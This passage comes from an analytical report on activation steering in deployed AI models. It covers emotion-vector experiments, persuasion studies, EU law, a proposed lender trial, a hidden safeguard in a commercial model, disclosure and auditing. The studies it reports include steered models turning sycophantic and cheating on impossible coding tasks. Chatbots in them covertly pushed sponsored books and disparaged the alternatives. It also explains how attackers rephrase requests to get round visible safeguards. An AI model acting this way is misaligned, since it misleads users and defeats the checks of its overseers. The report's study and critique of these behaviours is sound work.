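People rated the models with positive steering 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those with negative steering, but not significantly more helpful. They were also 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want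 the AI more while liking it less.

These comparisons set all the positive strengths against all the negative ones, so the difference between a steered model and an ordinary one is probably smaller. The participants were also paid volunteers who weren't buying anything. Several results still matter for the lender. Most effects peaked at a moderate strength of 0.5 and weakened at 1, so halving the strength may not make the steering safer. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth, and a single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. A brief trial could therefore overestimate how much customers like the steering and miss their growing attachment.

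The trial also found that, among people whose model had no memory of earlier chats, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding model did. The friendly manner apparently misled them into thinking the assistant knew them, which is close to trickery. A customer misled in the same way might assume that a loan offer took account of their finances.

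### What emotion vectors do to a model

A model steered towards a pleasant emotion can become too agreeable. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

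Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. The unsteered model explained coincidence and suggested a way to test the belief. The model steered with the "loving" vector at strength 0.1 called the paintings a profound gift. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama, where the sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at strength −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5.

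Sofroniew and colleagues measure steering strength relative to an activation's typical size, so a strength of 0.1 is a push of about 10% of that size. The lender's warmth vector has the same relative strength. The comparison is rough because the models and vectors differ, but it shows that a push of this size isn't necessarily mild.

Strong steering away from calm made the model shout at the user with the paintings to see a psychiatrist immediately, so the crisis service has good reason to avoid an agitated assistant. The model also cheated on impossible programming tasks in about 65% of attempts when calm was suppressed, compared with about 10% under strong steering towards calm. But a calm assistant that agrees more readily could accept a caller's belief that their family would be better off without them. Before launch, the service should send the steered model messages containing such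 beliefs and have clinicians judge the replies.

Transcripts may not reveal the steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, it cheated in every attempt at one programming task, compared with 30% of attempts without steering. Yet the text showed no clear sign of desperation. An auditor who searched the lender's transcripts for overly emotional language could miss steering that was changing the assistant's decisions.

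This study shows that steering can change whether a frontier model challenges a false belief. It involved no users, so it does not show how often people would act on the model's reply.

### How far AI systems can persuade people

The largest persuasion experiments used prompts instead of steering. They show how much influence a steered model might have if a steering vector could produce the same behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested this on people.

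*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

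The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

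Much of the advantage seems to come from giving people more information. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12, and the average number of claims in each condition closely tracked how much people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People also couldn't tell the difference, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

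In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

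This evidence is partly reassuring about warmth, because rapport may matter less than the quantity of information, at least for opinions about policy. Restricting the AI system reduced people's ratings of its arguments by 11.8 points but their sense of being understood by only 6.8. An auditor should therefore check whether a vector makes replies longer or adds claims, however the vector is labelled. The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for the lender's customers than for voters, because someone who signs a loan agreement during the conversation still has to repay the loan after the persuasion has worn off.

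*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest study to the sponsor case. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading chatbots. Most participants did not know that the researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
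|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots' strongest tactic was to make the alternatives look worse, by adding caveats to the other books or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. This fits the trickery account, because users paid too little attention to books that might have suited them better. An auditor testing a sponsor's vector would miss this tactic by checking only the statements about the sponsored product, so the auditor also has to compare how the assistant describes rival products with the steering on and off.

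Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. People the chatbots had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, so the persuasion seems to have created some real interest. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people didn't change their choice, but a book costs a few dollars, and Salvi and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to financial products.

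The evidence on political slant is less direct. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views, including one where nobody had prompted the chatbots to persuade. Steering could introduce a slant by accident, since in *SteeringSafety* vectors meant to reduce invented information also changed how often models agreed with political statements. No one has tested whether a slant introduced this way changes users' opinions.

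### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The prohibition applies to anyone who places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it could cover both a vendor that sells steering and a lender that applies it to customers in the EU. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A practice violates either provision only if it meets every element of that provision.

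| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal technique beyond a person's consciousness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
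| Decision | The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person or others, which has happened or is reasonably likely | The same |

The words "objective or effect" mean that a deployer can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Courts don't have to follow the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions, but regulators are likely to. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be financial, and lawful persuasion differs from manipulation because it is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to choose.

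Steering probably doesn't count as a subliminal technique, because the customer consciously reads every word and the hidden process takes place inside the model. "Purposefully manipulative or deceptive" fits better, but whether it applies depends on what the steered replies do to people, not just on the use of a vector. The three cases below are judged by inference from the wording of the Act, not from rulings.

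The crisis service's calm steering is probably lawful, because the service uses it to help callers make decisions, not to impair their judgement. Article 5(1)(b) could apply to a caller with a disability, but only if the service exploited that disability and distorted the caller's behaviour in a harmful way. The service's main legal risk would be continuing the steering after learning that it led people to delay calling an ambulance.

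The lender's general warmth is also likely to be lawful unless evidence shows that it distorts borrowing decisions. The distress trigger is the most likely to violate Article 5(1)(b). The guidelines mention that the provision may protect people who are over-indebted, even temporarily, though a customer who has missed one payment might not qualify. A regulator would also have to show that the steering materially changed such customers' behavior and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. A refinancing offer that lowered a customer's total costs would not meet the harm requirement, but one that trapped the customer in more expensive debt could.

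The sponsor's vector could well meet the first three elements of Article 5(1)(a). It hides a commercial aim, and the book experiment suggests that such promotion can change what many people choose. But choosing a slightly worse book isn't significant harm, so the ban may apply only if the product is something like a risky investment or an ineffective medicine. Complying with Article 5 is therefore weak evidence that steering is ethical, because the ban may not cover the case that philosophers would most readily call manipulation.

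### A randomised study of the lender's customers

None of the experiments above shows whether the lender's vector changes borrowing. The lender could test this by randomly assigning customers to an assistant with the steering on or off and comparing how many in each group take out a loan. Each customer should stay in the same group throughout, because the lender couldn't separate the effects of the two versions on someone who had used both. The study should begin only after the vector has passed the tests for wrong answers, and it should last at least a month, since some of the effects Kirk and colleagues found appeared only after repeated use.

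Suppose 20% of customers who ask about loans take one without steering, and the lender wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two take-up rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With these numbers,

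n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The lender therefore needs about 2,180 people, or 1,090 in each of two groups. If a tenth of them dropped out, it would have to recruit about 1,210 per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 22.5%, would require about 4,200 per group.

Customers in arrears are 15% of the lender's users, so each group of 1,090 would include only about 164 of them, too few to detect a rise smaller than about 13 or 14 points. The lender should instead recruit 1,090 customers in arrears and 1,090 other customers for each group. To test whether the steering affects one set of customers 5 points more than the other, it would need twice as many, about 2,180 from each set in each group. The lender has 6,000 customers in arrears, enough for a steered and an unsteered group of that size but not for a third group with a warm prompt.

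A rise in take-up wouldn't by itself prove manipulation. A friendlier assistant may encourage customers to ask questions and help them find a loan that suits them. The lender should therefore also measure the following:

- **Understanding.** Before signing, customers state the interest rate, the total they would repay and what happens if they miss a payment. If steered customers borrow more but know less, the steering is probably causing false beliefs.
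- **Suitability.** Independent debt advisers, who don't know which customers had the steered assistant, judge whether each loan suits the borrower.
- **Vulnerability.** Researchers compare the effect in customers who are in arrears or distressed with the effect in others. A larger effect in the vulnerable customers suggests that the steering exploits a weakness.
- **Reconsideration.** After deciding, customers learn about the steering and its purpose, and can change their minds without cost. The unsteered group receives equally detailed information about its assistant, because any new information may prompt second thoughts.

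Before the study begins, the lender should publish these measures, its analysis plan, and the result that would make it abandon the vector. Otherwise, the marketing department could treat a rise in unsuitable loans as a sales success.

### Consent and ethics review

If the steering does push customers into unsuitable loans, a study with real loans will put some of them further into debt. The lender should start with simulated loans, fictional account details and volunteers who receive a fixed payment. Simulated choices are less realistic, but they can reveal misunderstandings and show whether the steering affects anxious people more. The lender should move to real customers only if this stage gives no sign of harm. Even then, a person should check that each customer can afford the loan before it becomes binding.

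An ethics committee independent of the lender should approve both stages. The reviews of the experiments above provide a model. Hackenburg et al. and Kirk et al. obtained approval from a departmental committee at Oxford and from a review process at the UK AI Security Institute, and Salvi et al. from Princeton's review board. The risk to customers would be just as large if the lender called the comparison a product test and skipped the review.

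Consent is difficult because people who know exactly what a study is testing may behave differently. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed in general to studies involving deception, and told them afterwards about the sponsored books. The lender could tell volunteers that it is comparing versions of an assistant whose style may influence them, and explain the details at the end. A clause in its terms of service wouldn't be enough, because few customers read them and someone who urgently needs help with a debt can't freely decline. Refusing to take part must not affect a customer's loan, fees or access to human staff.

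Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a session and report harm, educational material every week, and a full explanation with further resources at the end of the study. The lender needs similar safeguards, as well as a free debt adviser and an independent person with the authority to stop the study. That person should review the results for customers in arrears separately during the study and apply stopping rules that the committee has approved in advance.

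The lender must also protect the transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of theirs because the conversations often contained personal data, and because transcripts labeled with how persuasive they were could help someone train a more persuasive model. The lender's data would show which replies led indebted people to borrow, so the committee should require the lender to keep that data from the marketing department and from the engineers who tune the vector.

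## Telling users and customers that a model is steered

Volunteers in the lender's study learn afterwards that engineers had steered their assistant, but ordinary customers learn it only if the lender tells them. Companies have rarely had to defend in public a decision about whether to tell customers. Anthropic had to in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with one safeguard it had designed to be invisible.

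### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, went to the general public. In its launch post, Anthropic said that separate AI systems called classifiers would screen requests to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the requests they flagged, and Anthropic would tell the user each time.

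The system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, covered a fourth subject that the launch post left out: requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as those for help with the systems that train them or with AI chip design. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The passage listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

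Even with those averages, the effect on the organisations concerned could be large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1). If each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore the ban. Understanding AI inferred in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the company was thinking particularly of rivals in China.

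The reaction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism from open-model researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared the model would become worse at the AI work in cancer and Alzheimer's research.

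Many of these critics objected to both the limit and its invisibility. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, described the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden limit as the damaging part. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. Willison (2026) collected its statements in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology.

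The version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now on its website describes the new arrangement. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus answers the request and a notice names the model that handled it. In the developer API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a structured category. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then records the fallback.

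The card's changelog for 11 June notes that Anthropic updated the behaviour of these safeguards and the passages about them. The entry doesn't mention that users couldn't see the first version. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic originally announced has to rely on copies such as Willison's.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever used steering for this purpose. The original passage listed the methods after "such as" and joined them with "or", so it doesn't show which of them were used. The revised card's section on model welfare, the possible interests of the model itself, adds only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of the three methods. The case therefore shows that a leading developer was prepared to use hidden steering on customers' requests, but not that a steering vector changed any customer's answer.

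The welfare section also reports that early prototypes of the safeguard unexpectedly made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, with signs of apparent distress. Anthropic tracked these signs and found no increase in the version it launched. When interviewed about the safeguard, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, although it still had some concerns. Whatever these signs mean for the model's welfare, the prototypes did more than make answers slightly less useful, so a company that plans to weaken answers in secret would have to test for side effects as carefully as one that plans to improve them.

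Visible fallback was still in use three months later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. This comes from the cybersecurity chapter, so it is weaker evidence for requests about frontier model development.

### The case for silence

Anthropic's main argument was that users who can see when a safeguard triggers can get round it by rephrasing a request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust before launch, and making it robust takes time.

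Many automated attacks depend on knowing whether a request was blocked. They send a request, check the result, change a few words and try again. A hidden safeguard makes this hard to tell. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of tasks and the weakened one solves 70%. By the formula used for the lender's study, an attacker would need to grade about 290 tasks from each version to detect the difference reliably. A visible notice would reveal the safeguard after a single request. The attacker may also have no sample of the full model's work for comparison.

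Anthropic also argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower. This makes sense if attackers probe for the limits of what is restricted. When they can see those limits, the developer has to restrict well beyond the dangerous requests, which blocks harmless ones too. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard would produce very few false positives, and after the reversal it warned that users might see more of them. If so, hiding the safeguard would spare some honest users a refusal.

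One weakness of this argument is that Anthropic didn't apply it to biology or cyberattacks, where a successful attack on the safeguard could do more immediate harm. According to the launch post, Anthropic had spent months making those classifiers robust, so it may have run out of time to do the same for the fourth. In that case, staying silent let it launch sooner, and it could have delayed the launch instead.

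Publishing the policy in the system card also undermined it. The rival laboratories that Anthropic wanted to slow down have staff who read system cards, so after 9 June they could treat any answer about training systems as suspect. People whom the detector flagged by mistake, such as a student working on a small model, were much less likely to have read page 13. Full secrecy would have avoided this problem, but it would have done far more damage if an employee had revealed the policy.

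### The case against silence

Users can't report an error they can't see, but when a visible classifier blocks a harmless question, they complain, and the company can use their complaints to correct the classifier. Anthropic said there were very few false positives but gave no rate, and a detector that flags a small share of traffic can still be wrong about many of the requests it flags. Suppose a detector flags 300 of every million requests (0.03%) and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless requests. Because almost all requests are harmless, about 100 of the 300 flags would be mistakes.

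Failing to tell users about steering can also mislead researchers. A scientist who asks for help with a training script and receives subtly worse code may conclude that the idea behind the experiment was bad. Safety researchers are especially at risk because much of their work involves training or modifying language models, which a detector could easily confuse with frontier development.

Hidden safeguards can also distort benchmark results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which probably explains the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden from the testers too, they would have reported the lower score as the model's ability. The launch post reported fallback in less than 5% of sessions overall, so an average over all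 users can be a poor guide to how often it happens in one kind of work.

The scope of a hidden safeguard can also grow without anyone outside the company noticing. If Anthropic had extended the policy from 0.03% of traffic to 3%, users might have sensed that answers were getting worse, but they couldn't have told a wider safeguard from an ordinary fault or a harder problem. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had made it perform worse.

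Once users know that some answers are deliberately weak, they have reason to doubt any disappointing answer about AI research, including the great majority that the company didn't alter. The company also has a conflict of interest when the people it slows down are its competitors. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but outsiders had no way to check whether the detector was flagging dangerous work or competitors' work.

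On balance, the case against hiding safeguards like this one is stronger. Anthropic could deny the capability with a visible fallback, and it kept silent mainly for speed and fewer refusals. No one has documented a specific project that the hidden version damaged, but the lack of reports is weak evidence because the people affected couldn't tell. In *Claude Fable 5*, thezvi called the original policy a serious mistake.

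The argument about probing does justify secrecy about how a detector works. But a company can announce that it restricts a subject, and mark every answer it restricts, without publishing the detector's threshold or training examples. If marking answers immediately would help attackers, the company could notify customers later. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse, so it could probably have identified affected customers afterwards and told those it had flagged by mistake.

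Some interventions don't need a notice at the moment they act. Someone who writes to a crisis service in a panic doesn't need a banner saying that the model is steered towards calm, and reading one could delay help. A plain statement on the service's website would be enough, provided the steering does nothing that person would object to. The Fable 5 safeguard was different because it worked against the user's request, and the user was relying on the answer.

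### Forms of disclosure

A company can disclose steering in five main ways, and the Fable 5 case illustrates the limits of several of them.

**Public documentation**, such as a system card or a help page, can explain an intervention's purpose at length and lets journalists and researchers examine it, but few users read it. Anthropic's original passage was public from the first day, but someone who read only the launch post would have believed that users would be told whenever any safeguard took effect. A company should therefore mention an intervention in the shortest document that discusses the same subject, and keep earlier versions of the text available when it changes.

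**A customer contract** can bind a company that supplies a model. Anthropic's terms restricted how customers could use Claude, but customers also need to know what the supplier may do to the model. The lender's contract with its cloud host could require the host to list every intervention, give 30 days' notice of any change and keep the logs an auditor would need. The contract would bind only the lender and the host, so it would not inform the lender's own customers.

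**A notice at each use** reaches the affected person at the right time. It suits conditional steering, because users can't tell from a general statement that "some replies may be adjusted" which ones were. When steering applies to every reply, one notice at the start of a conversation is enough, and people would learn to ignore a notice repeated in every message.

**A machine-readable flag** is a field in the response that software can read, such as the refusal category that Anthropic returns to developers. For steering, the field could give the version of the intervention record and whether steering was active for that reply. A benchmark tester could then separate steered answers from the rest automatically. However, the flag reaches only the developer's software. If the lender had built its assistant on Fable 5, a fallback to Opus 4.8 would appear in the lender's logs, but the customer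 would learn of it only if the lender told them.

A confidential report to a regulator can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a detector's threshold. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after a suspension, it announced plans to share more information with the US government. The announcement concerned security and testing, and there is no sign that it covers hidden changes to answers. A confidential report lets a regulator challenge a company's reasons, but it can't replace a notice to users because it gives them no warning.

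No single form of disclosure reaches everyone. Given the problems above, a sensible minimum would be to publicly document every intervention that affects what users receive, flag every affected reply in the logs, and notify the user whenever the steering could change a decision or lower the quality of an answer. The law may also require some of these disclosures, depending on the country and the product.

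### What each audience needs

How much detail a company should give about steering depends on what the reader has to decide. A customer needs to know whether to rely on a reply, and an auditor has to judge whether the company's account is true.

| Audience | What they need to know | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Users | That the company has adjusted the assistant, what changes, who benefits, and how to switch it off or reach a person | Layers, vectors and other technical settings |
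| Businesses that build on the model | Which requests it affects, how much quality changes, a flag on each affected reply, and notice of new versions | Other customers' settings and the detector's threshold |
| Researchers and benchmark testers | Which answers to exclude or report separately | Examples used to train a safeguard's detector |
| Auditors | The full intervention record, the vector, the code, the logs and all test results, under a duty of confidentiality | Nothing that bears on the audit |
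| Regulators | The purpose, the number of people affected, test results, complaints and incidents | Personal data that the inquiry doesn't require |
| The public | That the intervention exists, its purpose, its scale and a summary of the tests | Details that would help people evade a safeguard |

To decide what to withhold, a company can ask whether publishing a detail would help someone defeat a protection for other people. Publishing a fraud detector's threshold would, but publishing the layer and strength of a warmth vector wouldn't, because the vector isn't a protection that someone would try to evade. The lender may still want to keep those details from competitors, but that commercial reason shouldn't prevent an auditor from seeing them or a customer from learning that the vector exists.

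When a company withholds something, it should at least say so. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that many of its leading indicators of faster AI research are too sensitive to publish and that it removed them from its public risk report. Readers can't evaluate those indicators, but they know the indicators were removed and can ask who has seen them. The hidden safeguard gave users no such notice in the conversation itself.

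### Whether notices change what people do

Most experiments on AI disclosures have tested notices that people are dealing with a machine or that a recommendation is an advertisement. No published experiment seems to have tested a notice that a model is steered, so the evidence below is indirect.

Some disclosures greatly change how customers behave. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Tong and colleagues analysed a field experiment in which human staff or a chatbot made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient human staff when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it did so before the conversation. Customers became curt and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its sales script was the same.

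Other notices have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, even though almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

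Salvi and colleagues found something similar in their book experiment, where explicit "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbots' influence. This result is the closest to the lender's situation because the label revealed a commercial interest. The finding suggests that a customer can read a notice, believe it, and still be influenced just as much.

The experiments may have had different results because people could do different things with the information. Someone who learns at the start of a call that the caller is a machine can hang up, while someone who learns that an AI system wrote an argument can still read the argument and may find it convincing. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differ in their products, countries and years, and people are far more used to chatbots now than they were in 2019. If it is right, a notice about steering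 should come before the conversation and offer an alternative, such as an unsteered assistant.

The sales-call result also shows why a company might prefer a late or vague notice. A lender that expects to make fewer loans if it gives notice early has a reason to put the notice at the bottom of the page. An auditor should therefore check where and when the notice appears, as well as its wording.

The lender can test its own notice with volunteers and simulated accounts. It could assign them at random to see either no notice or the proposed one, then ask whether a friendly reply means that the lender has approved a request. If 50% would answer correctly without the notice and the lender wants to detect a rise to 60%, the formula for two groups gives

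n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

people in each group. (These and the lender's other details in this section are invented.) The lender should recruit that many from customers in arrears as well, because distress may affect how carefully people read.

Besides testing whether volunteers understand the notice, the lender could put a wrong due date in the simulated chat and count how many check it against their statement. If they understand the notice but don't check more often, it hasn't protected them from errors.

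### The lender's notice

The lender's first tested vector made the assistant agree with wrong due dates, and a notice can't excuse that defect. Telling customers to "check all dates" would make people who are already behind on their payments responsible for catching a known fault. The draft notice below is for a rebuilt vector that has passed the tests. The assistant shows the notice before its first reply.

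> You are chatting with an AI assistant, not a person. We have adjusted it to sound friendly, using the same setting for every customer. A friendly reply does not mean that we have agreed to a request or that a loan is right for you. The assistant can make mistakes, so we recommend checking fees and dates on your statement. You can choose "Plain replies" to turn off the friendly tone, or "Talk to a person". Neither choice affects your account.

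The notice avoids the word "steering", which would mean nothing to most customers. "We have adjusted it" makes clear that the lender is responsible. We included the second paragraph because customers could mistake warmth for agreement, or for advice that takes account of their finances. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial similarly mistook friendliness for personalisation.

The "Plain replies" button has to set the steering strength to zero in the serving code. Adding "please be less friendly" to the prompt instead might do very little, as Kirk and colleagues' simulated chats suggest. A customer who types that request should get the same result as pressing the button. The lender must also test the unsteered assistant, because customers who choose it shouldn't receive worse information.

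The assistant repeats the sentence about loans right before any loan offer. Each saved transcript shows the intervention record's version number, which the customer can quote in a complaint.

A link leads to a longer page, where the lender names the base model, gives the date of the last change, and explains that it introduced the steering after complaints about curt replies. The lender also reports any effect on loan sales that the randomised study found, and how often the assistant gave wrong answers with and without steering, with separate figures for customers in arrears. It leaves out the vector file and the layer number, but gives both to its auditor.

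The owner named in the intervention record is responsible for keeping the notice accurate. If the lender changed the steering strength for some customers, the phrase "the same setting for every customer" would become false. The approval process should therefore cover the notice as well as the intervention, and block a new setting until someone has checked the wording against it.

Marketing's proposed distress trigger would need a separate notice at the moment it acts. An honest version would read: "Our system has detected that you may be worried about money. We have made the assistant friendlier, and it may now suggest refinancing." That message would reveal a sensitive guess about the customer, possibly to someone else looking at the screen, and the guess might be wrong. A vaguer notice would avoid the embarrassment, but it would hide the fact the customer needs to judge the offer. If the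 lender isn't willing to show the honest version, it shouldn't run the trigger.

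## What an outside auditor can verify

The lender tells customers in a notice that the assistant uses the same setting for everyone. Customers can't check this, and an outside auditor can check it only if the lender agrees to give access or is legally required to.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities of the output words or some of the activations. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change all the activations. The taxonomy concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The paper's list of deployment settings to disclose includes the system prompt and sampling parameters,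 but not steering.

An auditor would also benefit from the serving logs and a switch that turns steering off. The order below is a proposal based on how steering works.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the product treats the messages the auditor sends | Whether steering, a prompt or training caused the behaviour |
| Outputs and a steering switch | What the switch changes, message by message | Whether the switch turns off every intervention |
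| Logs and configuration | Which replies the company recorded as steered, with which vector and strength | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Full white-box access | Where the steering acts, in which direction, how strongly and on what trigger | Whether the inspected system is the one serving users, and how the steering affects them |

### Outputs only

An auditor with only a customer account can still find harm. If the lender's assistant agrees with a wrong due date in 30 of 500 test chats (an invented figure, like the lender's other numbers in this section), the assistant has a defect, whatever the cause. To show that steering caused it, the auditor needs an unsteered version for comparison.

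The lender's base model is public, so the auditor can download it and run an unsteered copy for comparison. The auditor also needs the lender's prompt and sampling settings, because an instruction such as "be warm and patient" could change the outputs in the same way as steering. If the model were closed, only the developer could supply an unsteered copy.

Rare interventions are much harder to find. Suppose steering affects 0.03% of requests, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The probability that n random requests include no affected one is (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

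n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

A sample of 9,985 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, but the sample must be drawn at random from real traffic, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic expected the affected requests to cluster in very few organisations, so an auditor might send 100,000 questions about cooking and tax without triggering such a safeguard, but might trigger it immediately by asking about training language models.

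The auditor must also recognise an affected reply. If steering lowers the success rate on a set of tasks from 80% to 70%, one wrong answer shows almost nothing. The formula used for the lender's customer study gives the number of requests needed with steering and without it:

n = 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

With about 290 requests per arm, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This works only if the auditor knows which requests are affected and has an unsteered version to compare against. Collecting 290 affected requests by random sampling would take about 967,000 requests (290/0.0003).

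If the auditor couldn't separate affected requests from the rest, the overall success rate would fall only from 80% to 79.997%. Detecting that drop would take about 2.8 billion requests per arm. Random testing is therefore practical for common interventions, but the auditor needs a clue about the trigger to find a rare one, perhaps from a complaint, a company document or an employee.

### Detecting a changed model from its replies

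*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, June 2026) presents a black-box method for finding behaviour that a provider adds to suit its own policies or interests. The method compares the target model with models from other providers, because nobody can say what the correct amount of such behaviour would be.

The auditor chooses a subject that has raised suspicion and sends the same questions to every model. A separate embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each question, the target's deviation is the average distance between its reply and the m other replies:

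δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

Each d is one minus the cosine similarity between the lists for two replies. A statistical test then compares the target's average deviation across all questions with that of the baseline models. Another language model also scores the replies for signs such as evasiveness and refusal.

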